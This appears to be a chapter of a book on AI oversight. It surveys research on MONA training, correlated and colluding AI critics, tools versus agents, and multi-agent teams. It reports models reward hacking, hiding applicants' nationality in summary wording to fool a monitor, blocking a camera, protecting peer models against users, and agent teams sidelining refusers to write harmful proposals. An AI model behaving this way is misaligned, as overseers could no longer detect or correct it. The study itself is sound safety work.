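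The first experiment was much like this example. A Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote test cases for a programming problem, and then code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, but not on whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as a set that all had the same answer. Its code scored well on these tests and badly on better ones that the researchers had held back. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured score but did better on the held-back tests, although both versions received the same feedback at each step. The setting was rather artificial, because the researchers had first told the model to write bad code so that training had something to improve.

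In the second experiment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Ordinary training produced a model that almost never triggered the monitor, yet scored higher than was possible without using nationality.

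The ordinary model had learned to hide the applicant's nationality in the wording of its summaries. In one pair of applications that differed only in nationality, the summary for the Welsh applicant called her debt-to-income ratio very low, while the summary for the English applicant warned that she had very little money left after her expenses. A person reading either summary would find nothing odd. When the researchers switched the nationalities on applications, the ordinary model's performance fell sharply, while the MONA model's hardly changed.

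In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's signal, so it rewarded mentions of nationality. The ordinary model still hid the information, probably because it already tended not to mention nationality before this training. The penalty therefore didn't cause the hidden message, and removing it wouldn't have been enough to prevent one.

The third experiment used a grid on which an agent pushes boxes into a hole for one point each. A camera ends the task after it detects a box going in. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera with one box and then score with both, whereas the MONA agent pushed in a single box, as intended. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the MONA agent had to look further ahead to complete the task, but it still succeeded without cheating over a range of planning distances.

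The method depends on keeping real outcomes out of the approval. Farquhar and colleagues tried judging each loan summary by passing it to a fixed copy of the model and scoring the resulting decision, which measures whether the summary is useful. The model being trained learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, and the fixed copy responded to that tone. A company that revises its plans based on results should therefore be careful about also using those results to train the models that write the plans.

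Under MONA, an agent can still gain by making its current step look better than it is, and letting it argue for the step can strengthen that incentive. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating that takes only one step, such as writing code that recognises the expected tests and prints the right answers. It removes a reward for long schemes, but a persona could still have a tendency towards them from another source.

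MONA can also reduce performance. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol partly through a move that top players at first took for a blunder. An overseer would probably have refused to approve it. The company might miss an unusually good factory design in the same way, although it would also avoid some bad ones that only looked brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, for which they thought more monitoring would be enough.

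Farquhar and colleagues advise users of the method to make each step the largest unit that the overseer can evaluate accurately. The managers may be able to judge an order for one reactor vessel, but probably not a complete design for the plant. Dividing the work into smaller steps takes up more of their time.

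## Whether models that check each other fail together

Managers who don't have time to judge every step have to leave some of the judging to other models. An open agency relies on this throughout, so its safety depends less on any single model than on whether the proposers, critics and monitors fail together. They could do this by colluding or by making the same mistake, and a design that prevents collusion may do nothing about shared mistakes.

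### Drexler's case against inevitable collusion

Drexler argued in 2019 that whether two powerful AI systems would side with each other against their users depends on conditions that designers can choose. He was answering people who doubt that one such system can safely check another, who often assume that the two would collude. He was writing about oracles, which answer questions but don't act, and he allowed that any of them might have a reason to deceive people.

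Collusion is easier among a few systems than among many, and easier if it can succeed when some of them don't take part. Similar histories and aims also make it easier. So do repeated dealings, provided that each system can observe what the others did, because a critic that doesn't report a bad plan can then expect help in return later. The systems also need information showing that the others are in the same position. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, a later version of Drexler's argument, adds free communication to these conditions.

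He thinks ordinary engineering tends to produce the opposite conditions. Competing proposers and varied critics improve plans, and any one critic can spoil a conspiracy by reporting what it finds. Fixed models that keep no memory between problems give more stable results, and they can't return favours. Engineers also limit the connections between components to avoid unwanted dependencies, and give each component only the information it needs.

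Most of this is plausible for critics, which can review a plan once and retain nothing afterward. It fits long-running agents less well, since their scaffolds store notes between steps. Drexler advises using different systems, but he later remarked that one large model could in principle fill every role in an open agency. Such an agency would have separate roles but few of the differences that make collusion hard.

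Drexler's argument concerns collusion, and some of his measures do little about shared error:

| Condition that helps collusion | Drexler's alternative | Effect of the alternative on shared error |
|---|---|---|
| Few systems | Many systems | Small if they all have the same blind spot |
| Collusion works even if some refuse | One objection can expose the plan | Helps only if at least one critic sees the flaw |
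| Similar histories and aims | Different histories and opposed aims | Helps if the systems also make different mistakes |
| Free communication | A few limited channels | Stops critics from copying each other's errors, but also from correcting them |
| Repeated dealings in full view | Single decisions, mostly unseen | Little or none |
| Shared knowledge of the situation | Only the information each task needs | Can make it worse if critics lack the context that reveals the flaw |

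### Five critics and one blind spot

Models can make the same mistake without intending to or communicating with each other. For example, the blood tests in the trial plan come so late that they could miss liver damage. If all the critics learned from texts with little information on how fast livers recover, they may all approve the plan, even though none of them tried to help the proposer.

Suppose five critics each miss 20 per cent of seriously flawed plans. If their misses are independent, the chance that all five miss the same plan is 0.2⁵, or 0.032 per cent. Now suppose that half of each critic's misses come from one blind spot that they all share. The blind spot covers 10 per cent of flawed plans. On the other 90 per cent, each critic misses independently with a probability of 0.111, which brings its total back to 20 per cent. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*,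 gives a formula for this kind of case. With m critics,

P(all miss) = π + (1 − π) × αᵐ

where π is the share of plans in the common blind spot and α is each critic's chance of missing any other plan. For the five critics, this comes to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.111⁵, which is just over 10 per cent. They fail together more than 300 times as often as independent critics would, although each of them looks just as good when tested alone. Hiring fifteen more critics with the same blind spot would leave the figure at 10 per cent.

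Researchers usually measure how alike models are by the correlation between their errors, averaged over pairs. In this example it is 0.44. Chen shows that this average doesn't determine how often three or more models all fail together. Suppose three critics each miss half of all flawed plans, and any two of them both miss a quarter. All three might miss the same quarter of the plans, with each critic alone missing a different quarter. Or they might never all fail together, because each pair misses a different quarter and all three catch the rest. A company with more than two critics therefore has to count their joint failures directly.

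### How often language models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models picked the same wrong answer when both were wrong, using thousands of multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, the average was 60 per cent, compared with the 33 per cent expected if models picked wrong answers at random. Across 349 models on the other, it was 42 per cent, compared with an expected 13 per cent.

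Models agreed more often when they shared a developer or a basic design, but accurate models also tended to agree when they shared neither. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions they both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that allows for the fact that two good models will often agree simply by being right:

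similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time, with independent errors, should agree on about 81 per cent of questions. If they agree on 90.5 per cent, that is 9.5 points more than expected out of a possible 19, so their similarity is 0.5. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy, compared each model with those from other developers in its group, and found that the more capable models made more similar mistakes.

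Nine models also judged other models' free-text answers without seeing the correct answers. All nine gave higher marks to models more like themselves, even after allowing for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers right and 67 per cent of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version, 51 per cent to 41. A judge that shares a mistake with the model it is marking will count the mistake as correct.

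Errors in the official answers could explain part of the trend with capability, since good models will agree whenever the answer key is wrong. The trend also doesn't mean that better models fail together more often. Suppose the five critics improve until each misses only 5 per cent of flawed plans, with 90 per cent of those misses in the blind spot they share. Their errors are now far more alike, but all five miss the same flawed plan only 4.5 per cent of the time, down from 10. The company is safer, though four of the five critics add almost nothing.

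Studies from 2026 measured how much a group of models adds. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The right answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the number of independent votes they are worth is

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

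The average correlation between judges was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes (9 / 4.13). The panel was right 72.0 per cent of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8 per cent of the time. When all nine agreed, they were wrong on 9.1 per cent of items, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02 per cent.

Many of these items were ambiguous, and some of the "errors" were probably defensible readings. But even on items where at least 80 per cent of people agreed, the panel was equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

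Repeated answers from one model add even less. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models estimated quantities that people can work out only roughly. The errors in two answers had a correlation of 0.906 when both came from the same model and 0.591 when they came from different models. By the same formula, 30 answers from one model are equivalent to 1.10 independent answers, and 30 from different models are equivalent to 1.65.

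Chen's own measurements covered 67 models from 21 providers, including some of the strongest available in June 2026. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 per cent, about two and a half times the rate that their pairwise correlations predicted. On graduate science questions with multiple-choice answers, at least one model got each question right. When Chen removed the options and asked for free answers, every model failed on the same 10 of 79 questions. Reviewing a plan is much more like the free-answer version, because nobody gives the critic a list of possible flaws. However, a panel of five models graded the free answers, and such a panel can share errors too.

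### Models that favour or protect other models

A critic might also be lenient towards a plan because of who wrote it. Models differ in how they judge their own work. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), eight of 20 models favoured their own answers, nine marked them down, and three showed almost no bias. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, found that judges were modestly lenient towards models from their own family. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that models rate an action as safer and more correct when they believe they took it themselves, which is a good reason not to have a model approve its own plan in the same conversation.

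Using a critic from another developer doesn't remove a preference that all models share. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed an experiment in which five models chose between two descriptions of the same product, research paper or film, one written by a person and one by a model. The models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77 to 95 per cent of the time, depending on the model, while people chose them 36 per cent of the time. The models' extra preference for their own writing was only about 2 percentage points and could have been due to chance. If an engineer at the drug company submits a plan alongside several from models, all the critics may favour the models' plans for reasons unrelated to quality.

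Some models go beyond leniency and act against their users' instructions to protect another model. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a 2026 machine learning conference paper, reports that all eight models tested, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, sometimes did this without being told to, at rates of up to 99 per cent. They did it more for models that had cooperated with them, but also for ones they recognised as uncooperative. According to Fortune (2026), the researchers suggested that the models may be copying human loyalty or may have a general aversion to harming other agents.

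The researchers had told the models about the other model and their past dealings with it, so the rates don't show how often this happens in ordinary work. Still, the finding complicates Drexler's argument, which is about systems that work out whether they would gain by colluding. A monitor that simply tends to protect other models would do so without being promised a favour in return. His advice to limit information may still help. *From Safety Risk to Design Principle* (2026) proposes hiding the models' identities from any model that supervises them, which barely hinders a supervisor that only needs to see the work.

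### Whether very capable systems would cooperate against people

Eliezer Yudkowsky expects checks of this kind to fail once the systems are capable enough. Suppose the proposer and the critic would each rather share control of the company's money than earn a good score. Each could study how the other reasons and conclude that the other will cooperate if it cooperates too, and they might do this without exchanging a message. People would then in effect face a single agent again.

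Drexler argues in a footnote that if a system can infer from very little evidence that others like it exist, it can also infer that there are systems unlike it, including judges and competitors with opposing aims. It would then see that deception is risky. This is a good answer to the claim that collusion is automatic, but systems with different aims could still collude, just as firms that compete for the same customers sometimes fix prices.

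Whether Drexler or Yudkowsky is right depends largely on the critic's goals. A critic that aims only for a high score on the present plan does best by reporting the flaw, as long as its graders reward that. Yudkowsky's argument requires critics that would give up a guaranteed reward for a share of something larger and more distant. There is little evidence on this so far. Models can become reward-seeking in training, which would favour Drexler if the reward is for finding faults, but the models that protected others had no such reward on offer. Drexler also quotes a 2015 remark by Christiano that the argument for robust collusion rests on many unstated assumptions, and that nobody had yet set it out explicitly enough to assess.

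Dalrymple finds Drexler's argument convincing for large groups of systems if people design them carefully. But he agrees with Yudkowsky about unconstrained two-player games such as debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person decides who won. He expects the probability of collusion in such games to approach 1 as the systems become more capable.

Using more systems might make collusion less likely. Suppose each system would join a conspiracy with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others, and one refusal is enough to expose it. Two systems would collude 81 per cent of the time, but 20 would collude only 12 per cent of the time. If the 20 are copies of one model, they will probably all decide the same way, and the figure stays close to 90 per cent. If greater capability raises each system's probability to 0.999, even 20 independent systems collude 98 per cent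 of the time. Dalrymple's position therefore depends on designing some of the systems to refuse, not just on having many of them.

He also relies on giving the systems few means of colluding. When ordinary software checks every result, as in his proposal, an AI system's hints about where to search are a poor way to message another system.

### Finding and paying for different checkers

The measurements suggest that choosing critics from different developers, in the hope that their training data differ, does little to reduce shared error. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the seven that remained were together worth 1.93 votes, less than the original nine had been worth. In each of the three pairs with the most similar errors, the two judges came from different developers.

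Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why less similar critics may not help much. If two critics accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, then the chance that both accept the same false claim is

P(both accept) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each accept 20 per cent of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both accept 9.8 per cent of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 would reduce this share to 8.2 per cent, while halving both error rates instead would reduce it to 4.2 per cent. Gorbett and colleagues found much the same in 15 open models, using simple classifiers to read each model's judgement from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that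 both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another type of classifier, that share was slightly higher for mixed pairs than for pairs from the same family.

Some models make different errors. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), the errors of the two most accurate models, a Claude and a Gemini, had a correlation of only 0.12 across 62 tasks, while those of a group of less accurate models averaged 0.90. In Kohli's study, though, a Claude and a Gemini model had the most similar errors of any pair. Chen found that teams of different models of similar quality beat repeated answers from the best single model by an average of 2.7 percentage points, whereas mixing strong and weak models usually made the majority vote worse than the best model alone. The company would do better to choose critics by how they perform together on its own kind of plan than by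 who made them.

The company could test whether critics fail together by planting known flaws in plans and counting how often every critic misses the same flaw. If the critics jointly missed none of 60 planted flaws, the true rate of joint misses could still be almost 5 per cent. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 1 per cent, the company would need to plant about 300 flaws and see no joint misses. Planted flaws may also be easier to catch than real ones. *RTLReviewBench* (2026), which tested 12 AI reviewers on code for designing chips, found that artificial bugs understated how often the reviewers missed real ones.

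The company can test for shared errors more easily, without an answer key, by asking two critics to judge a claim and its opposite separately, such as "this reactor can withstand more pressure than that one" and "this reactor can withstand less". If both critics accept both claims, they share an error whatever the truth is. The test misses a shared error when both critics consistently accept only the false claim.

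Rewarding critics for finding faults gives them a reason to object when the others approve, but it can also produce too many objections. The most common error in *RTLReviewBench* was rejecting correct code. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports the same tendency in ordinary software and finds that more elaborate instructions could make it worse. If five critics each wrongly object to 20 per cent of sound plans, independently of one another, and any objection stops a plan, 67 per cent of sound plans will fail review. The managers would soon learn to ignore the critics. Rewards should therefore depend on someone confirming the fault, which takes time and requires evidence that the critics can't all misjudge.

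That evidence can come from outside the models. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that AI review of code is unreliable in both directions without a fixed standard to check against. Engineers could run a pressure simulation for the plant, and the people running the trial could ask a liver specialist. People share errors too, but Kohli estimated that human panels had about twice as many independent votes as the models did.

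All these measures become more expensive when a few base models dominate the market. A base model is a large network that many companies adapt into their own products, so critics from five suppliers may all run on the same one. *Three Ceilings* (2026) notes that even separate base models can share errors, because developers train on much of the same text and sometimes on each other's outputs. Training a new base model on different data is far beyond the budget of a drug company. The company might instead use a weaker critic whose errors overlap less with the other critic's, though the gain can be small. By Gorbett and colleagues' formula, if one critic accepts 20 per cent of false claims, another accepts 30 per cent, and their errors have a correlation of only 0.1, both will accept 7.8 per cent of false claims. Two of the better critics with a correlation of 0.26 would both accept 8.2 per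 cent. If the developer of a shared base model updates it, critics from several suppliers may change on the same day, and the company has to repeat its tests on all of them.

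## Acting through one agent or through many with limited tasks

Critics can catch a bad plan only if there is a pause between planning and acting. Open agency relies on companies keeping this pause and then handing the work to agents with limited tasks. The pause delays the work, and dividing the work among agents can lower its quality.

### Tools and agents

*Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) made an early case for keeping planning and action apart. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, a research charity, for assuming that any very capable AI would be an agent. His counterexample was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. The driver can follow that route, ignore it or change a setting.

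In Karnofsky's terms, a tool and an agent both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the data they have. The tool then shows the user that action and its likely effects, while the agent carries it out. If programmers can separate the calculation from the action, they can always have the software display the result instead of acting on it. Karnofsky thought they could separate these steps in nearly all the software of the time, and he expected very general AI to work the same way. A tool that needs more data can recommend collecting it. In the drug project, it would recommend an extra blood test, and a doctor would decide whether to order one.

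The essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, replied that tools will lose to agents for two reasons. The first is economic. If a person takes a share h of the time a process needs, and the AI's part becomes k times faster, then

speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h) / k)

Suppose an AI system takes an hour to prepare a purchase order and a manager takes an hour to approve it, so h is 0.5. If the system becomes ten times faster, the whole process takes 66 minutes instead of 120, and the manager accounts for 60 of them. However fast the system gets, the process can never be more than twice as fast as before. A trading firm that kept such a step would soon lose to one that dropped it.

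People who work with AI systems may also stop contributing anything useful. In "advanced chess", where people and programs play as teams, strong players at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By about 2007, teams increasingly won by exploiting mistakes made by the human on the opposing team, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

By the same formula, removing human approval saves little time when the work itself is slow. If a stage of the kidney-drug trial takes eight weeks and its approval takes a day, removing the approval saves less than 2 per cent of the time. The pressure to drop human approval is therefore strongest for trading and routine purchases, and much weaker for the decisions Drexler most wants people to keep.

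Gwern's second reason is that agents will be more intelligent, because a system that can act can choose what to learn from. It can run an experiment to settle a question, or stop a trial once the result is clear. An agent can also always behave like a tool by only answering questions, so in principle the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. This is a good argument for letting systems make choices, but many of the choices in the essay happen inside a computation, such as which part of an input to focus on or which examples to train on. A system can make these choices without permission to spend money. The drug company could let a model run thousands of simulations of a reactor and still require a signature before it orders steel.

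Language models have made it harder to distinguish tools from agents. They get much of their ability from predicting existing text, which seems like a way to train a tool, yet Gwern was struck by how well GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, could play the part of an agent after this training alone. A scaffold is enough to turn a model that can plan into an agent.

Companies now sell AI agents. OpenAI, for example, has sold its subscribers agents that use a web browser and carry out tasks such as shopping for them. This is strong evidence for Gwern's economic forecast and against Karnofsky's expectation that tools would be the default. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, likewise argues that AI companies build agents because their users want them.

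But a user still decides what such an agent can access. If the user connects an email account without a means of payment, the agent can write to a supplier but can't pay one. This limit on access works whether or not planning and action happen in the same system. Drexler's limited tasks depend more on such restrictions than on keeping AI systems from acting at all.

### Can a service stay limited?

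In a 2022 post, Soares objects to AI services on the grounds that the parts will be either too weak to matter or generally intelligent and dangerous. He is replying to imaginary versions of other researchers, and he warns that he is probably misunderstanding some of their proposals. The imaginary Drexler says that good engineers would split AI into separate services, none with its own goals for the future. Soares replies that this tries to avoid the central problem of alignment instead of solving it. He sees that problem as keeping a system directed at a chosen aim while its abilities grow suddenly and spread to new fields.

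Drexler answers that other systems can check a very capable part that has no authority to act. He accepts the second half of Soares's dilemma but denies that it is fatal. Whether he is right depends on the checking systems, which may share the errors of the part they check. Dalrymple gives a similar answer for his own design, which uses a formal specification and a proof checker instead. He is willing to describe this as routing around the problem, because he sees the design as a way to get through a dangerous period and expects people to need something more ambitious later.

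Soares also objects that even if one company divides its systems carefully, someone else may build an undivided one that quickly becomes powerful enough to end the world. Drexler counters in his report that very capable services could exist before very capable general agents, and that people could use those services to build defences that would constrain such agents when they arrived. This requires time between the two, but anyone with access to powerful services could combine them into an agent, or have them design one, as soon as the services became available. Drexler accepts that people could do this.

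*Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* argues that tools may well be components of AI systems that follow instructions properly, but that people who can build those systems could probably use the same methods to build misaligned agents. It also quotes Drexler as saying that the importance of concerns about agents is "assumed, not debated". Drexler's answer is reasonable for what happens inside a well-run company, but much weaker for what happens when other companies don't copy it.

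### When several agents do better than one

A company is more likely to divide its work among several agents if they do it well. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the largest controlled comparison of single agents and teams. It tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six kinds of task. The single agent and four types of team had the same tools and instructions and a comparable computing budget. In the first type of team, a coordinator assigned the work and checked the results. In the second, the agents debated until they agreed. In the third, they worked separately and a program joined their answers without comparing them. The fourth combined a coordinator with some direct messages between agents.

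The table shows the results for four of the tasks. Each change is relative to the single agent's success rate.

| Task | Single agent | Team with a coordinator | Team that debates | Team without communication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +74.5% | +57% |
| Research on the web | 31.8% | +0.2% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Common office tasks | 62.9% | −1.2% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Making objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | −50.3% | −41.5% | −70.0% |

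Financial analysis divides well among agents because one can read company filings while another looks for news about a merger, but the Minecraft task divides poorly. To make a wall from diorite, a type of stone, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed six blocks and crafted the wall. A team of three assigned one agent to research the recipe, which takes one step to look up, and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, so only the third did useful work. The total computing budget was fixed, so every message between agents left less for the task.

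Kim and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to predict when extra agents help. In it, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236 × P

where P is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations from the average. The effect is zero when P is about 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of roughly 45 per cent. Below that, a team tends to help, and above it, coordination tends to cost more than it adds. If the rule is right, teams will become less useful for any given task as models improve.

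The rule is fairly rough. The full model explains about 37 per cent of the variation in performance, and the interaction behind the threshold was no longer statistically significant after Kim and colleagues applied a stricter correction. The rule also comes from tasks that agents carry out without a customer to talk to.

In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, Yang and Shi (2026) tested the rule on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. They compared a single agent with a team of three built on the same model: one planned and spoke to the customer, one looked up and changed records, and one advised on company policy. In about 7,950 conversations, the team never did reliably better than the single agent with the simulated customer they used throughout. It did worse in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and company that passed their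 checks, and tied in the other. In the two combinations where the rule predicted that a team would help, the team did worse by 13 and 22 percentage points. Without a limit on how much it could write, the team at best matched the single agent, using 5.5 times as much text.

The team was flawed because its planner never saw the technical descriptions of the tools, which only the agent that used them had. About three quarters of the planner's orders to change a record were not carried out exactly as written. Yang and Shi had preregistered a plan to fix this kind of problem and rerun the test, but they reported the original team's results instead. A better team might have done better, but anyone who separates planning from execution still has to make sure that the planner knows what the executors can do, which a single agent already knows.

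### The cost of passing information on

Research on reasoning suggests that teams are weaker for a more general reason, which is that agents report to each other in summaries and can't recover what a summary leaves out. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave single agents and five types of team the same reasoning budget on questions that require combining several facts. The single agents did as well or better unless something made it hard for them to use all the text they were given. Many reported advantages of teams may therefore come from the extra computing they use.

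A single agent can also specialise without becoming a team. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) replaced separate agents with one agent that picks from a library of written skills. The single agent performed almost as well as the team, with far less text and delay. It did less well once the library passed a certain size, mainly because it confused similar skills. Sorting the skills into groups helped.

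Anthropic's experiments show that results depend heavily on whether agents need each other's work. In *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 pieces of software. With the Claude Mythos Preview model, the team found 266 flaws, while independent agents with assigned places to search found 21 using about a quarter as much text. About half of the team's flaws were outside the places assigned to the independent agents. Where both methods searched, they used about the same amount of text per flaw. The two methods found only 12 flaws in common, so a company that wants to find as many as possible has good reason to use both.

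An agent that misses a security flaw doesn't spoil another agent's search. The results were much worse when Anthropic asked groups of agents to build a fantasy game together, where each piece of code had to fit with the rest. Older models often made conflicting changes and abandoned them. Some newer ones avoided conflict by rarely editing each other's files, and only Claude Sonnet 5 shared a good deal of code while still getting most of its changes accepted. All the games were bad, and telling the agents which teams to form or putting one agent in charge made little difference.

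In another experiment, groups of four agents had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, and only one agent knew each decisive fact. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time. Groups of the other models did so 17 to 36 per cent of the time, worse than chance, because the agents mostly settled on what they already agreed about. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

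This could easily happen at the drug company. If its agents for purchasing, construction and finance all know that a supplier is cheap, and only the agent for quality control knows that the supplier's last three vessels leaked, the group may well buy the vessels. The company could address this by sending the quality report to whoever makes the decision, rather than relying on discussion to bring it out.

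An earlier study by Mert Cemri and colleagues, *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), sorted such breakdowns into 14 types, including poor specification of the work, poor coordination and inadequate checking of the result. The drug company's best chance of avoiding them is to give agents tasks with clear inputs and outputs. Anthropic found that agents already work together efficiently when they can treat each other like tools, but struggle when they have to deal with each other as long-term colleagues. This supports Drexler's case for limited tasks, at least where a project can be divided into them.

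### Twelve tasks that reward harm

A team of AI agents may do better work than a single agent but also do more harm. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied this in an Anthropic-led project, *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*. They define an "AI organization" as a group of language model agents that have different roles, communicate with each other and work towards one goal. They compared organizations with single agents running on the same model, using 12 tasks where the harmful course is usually also more profitable.

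In ten of the tasks, a client asked a consultancy for a business proposal. Each situation was modelled on conduct that a US federal agency had taken action against, such as discriminatory lending or cheating on emissions tests. The consultancy's agents played managers, specialists and interns who emailed each other in rounds, and the communication director wrote the proposal. The single agent got the same request and a list of the roles, and had to simulate a discussion among them before writing. This made it less likely that any difference between the single agent and the group came from role play alone.

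Seven models from different providers graded each proposal from 1 to 7 on business value and on ethics. For business value, each model played a sceptical client and judged whether the proposal addressed the client's actual problem, had new ideas, gave detailed steps, cut costs, moved quickly and created value. For ethics, it used eight questions on topics such as discrimination, cruelty and privacy, adapted from the published constitution that Anthropic trains Claude to follow. The ethics score measures adherence to one developer's guidelines, and Shen and colleagues don't claim it measures more. Proposals also lose points on the business scale for switching to a more ethical problem than the one the client posed, so the scales themselves create part of the trade-off between the two scores.

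The other two tasks were for a software team, in which a project manager divided the job among coding agents. Each coder needed another coder's approval before finishing a part. One task was to recommend 50 news articles that would attract as many views as possible, from a collection in which false stories tended to attract more views. The other was to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one. The researchers ran the finished programs on new data. For the news task, they used views for the business score and false articles for the ethics score. For the sepsis task, they used cost and missed cases.

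With Claude Opus 4.1, organizations had better business scores and worse ethics scores than single agents on average in both settings. In the consultancy, single agents scored 2.92 points higher for ethics. Refusals explain only about a fifth of this difference. Single agents refused more often, and refusals received very high ethics scores, but the difference was still 2.27 points when Shen and colleagues excluded refusals.

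As a check on the graders, people recruited online rated 74 of the proposals without knowing what had produced them. They judged what each proposal would do if carried out, so cautious wording did not raise its rating. On a scale from 0 to 1, proposals from single agents averaged 0.72 and those from organizations 0.38. Only one person rated each proposal, and none was an expert in ethics, but the difference is too large to be explained by the graders' taste in wording.

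In one scenario, a bank wanted to earn more from lending and noted that poorer customers and some minority groups were especially profitable because they often refinanced or paid late fees. The single agent refused to target them and instead proposed ways to improve customers' finances. According to Shen and colleagues' summary, on a scale from 0 to 1, the single agent averaged 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while the organization of agents averaged 0.8 and 0.35. One organization proposed finding customers in postal areas with household incomes below $45,000 and keeping them refinancing. Its proposal also included a system of documents for defending the scheme to regulators.

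### How a team loses a constraint

When a manager agent divides a job among other agents, each usually sees only its own part. An agent asked to project a loan's income has no particular reason to ask who will be paying, and hasn't been told to. In the consultancy, agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while those with narrow tasks usually didn't. The single agent saw the whole request and almost always discussed its ethics.

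One run of the news task shows what this can do to a piece of software. The single agent ranked articles by

engagement × (1 − 0.7 × risk of misinformation)

With this rule, an article that scores 0.8 for engagement gets 0.74 if its risk is 0.1, and only 0.30 if its risk is 0.9. In the team, one agent wrote documentation saying that the system would minimise misinformation. A different agent wrote the ranking rule, which was

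0.7 × misinformation score + 0.3 × confidence

and put the highest scores first. An article with a confidence of 0.8 would get 0.31 if its misinformation score was 0.1, and 0.87 if it was 0.9. The team's top 50 articles were 88 per cent misinformation, compared with 20 per cent for the single agent, and they attracted 4.1 million views instead of 2.7 million.

The team's rule would make sense for a list of articles to fact-check, where the worst should come first. Perhaps the agent that wrote it had such a list in mind. If so, the harm came from a misunderstanding, not from any agent preferring views to truth, and better coordination might have prevented it. The managers of a real news site would get the same bad recommendations either way.

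The peer reviews did little to help. Reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the work without comparing it with their own. In another run of the news task, an agent devised a way to maximise misinformation and asked the agent in charge of the ranking to approve it. That agent had written a more balanced method, but it approved the proposal without mentioning the conflict. When an agent in the consultancy suggested something harmful, others often added a warning but left the suggestion in place.

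Other agents could also bypass one that refused. They ignored its emails, stopped writing to it and passed their work to the agents still taking part. The communication director then wrote a proposal based on contributions that came mainly from the willing agents.

Five agents can be much safer than one or much more dangerous, depending on what happens when one of them refuses a harmful job. Suppose each agent would refuse with a probability of 0.6, independently of the others. A single agent would stop the job 60 per cent of the time. With five agents, if one refusal is enough to stop the job, it stops 99 per cent of the time (1 − 0.4⁵). If the others can work around any agent that refuses, the job stops only when all five refuse, which happens 8 per cent of the time (0.6⁵). Agents that share a model won't refuse independently, so in practice the figures for five agents would both be closer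 to 60 per cent.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* argues that a group of agents may lack properties that each member has, including a willingness to accept correction, and may have dangerous abilities that no member has.

### Which models and which teams

The gap was not the same for every model. Shen and colleagues repeated the tests with Claude Opus 4.5, a later model that Anthropic had specifically evaluated for safety when working as an agent. If the organization's scores improved, this could be because the newer model is more cautious everywhere or because it behaves better in groups. To separate the two, they fitted

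score = β₁ × team + β₂ × newer + β₃ × team × newer

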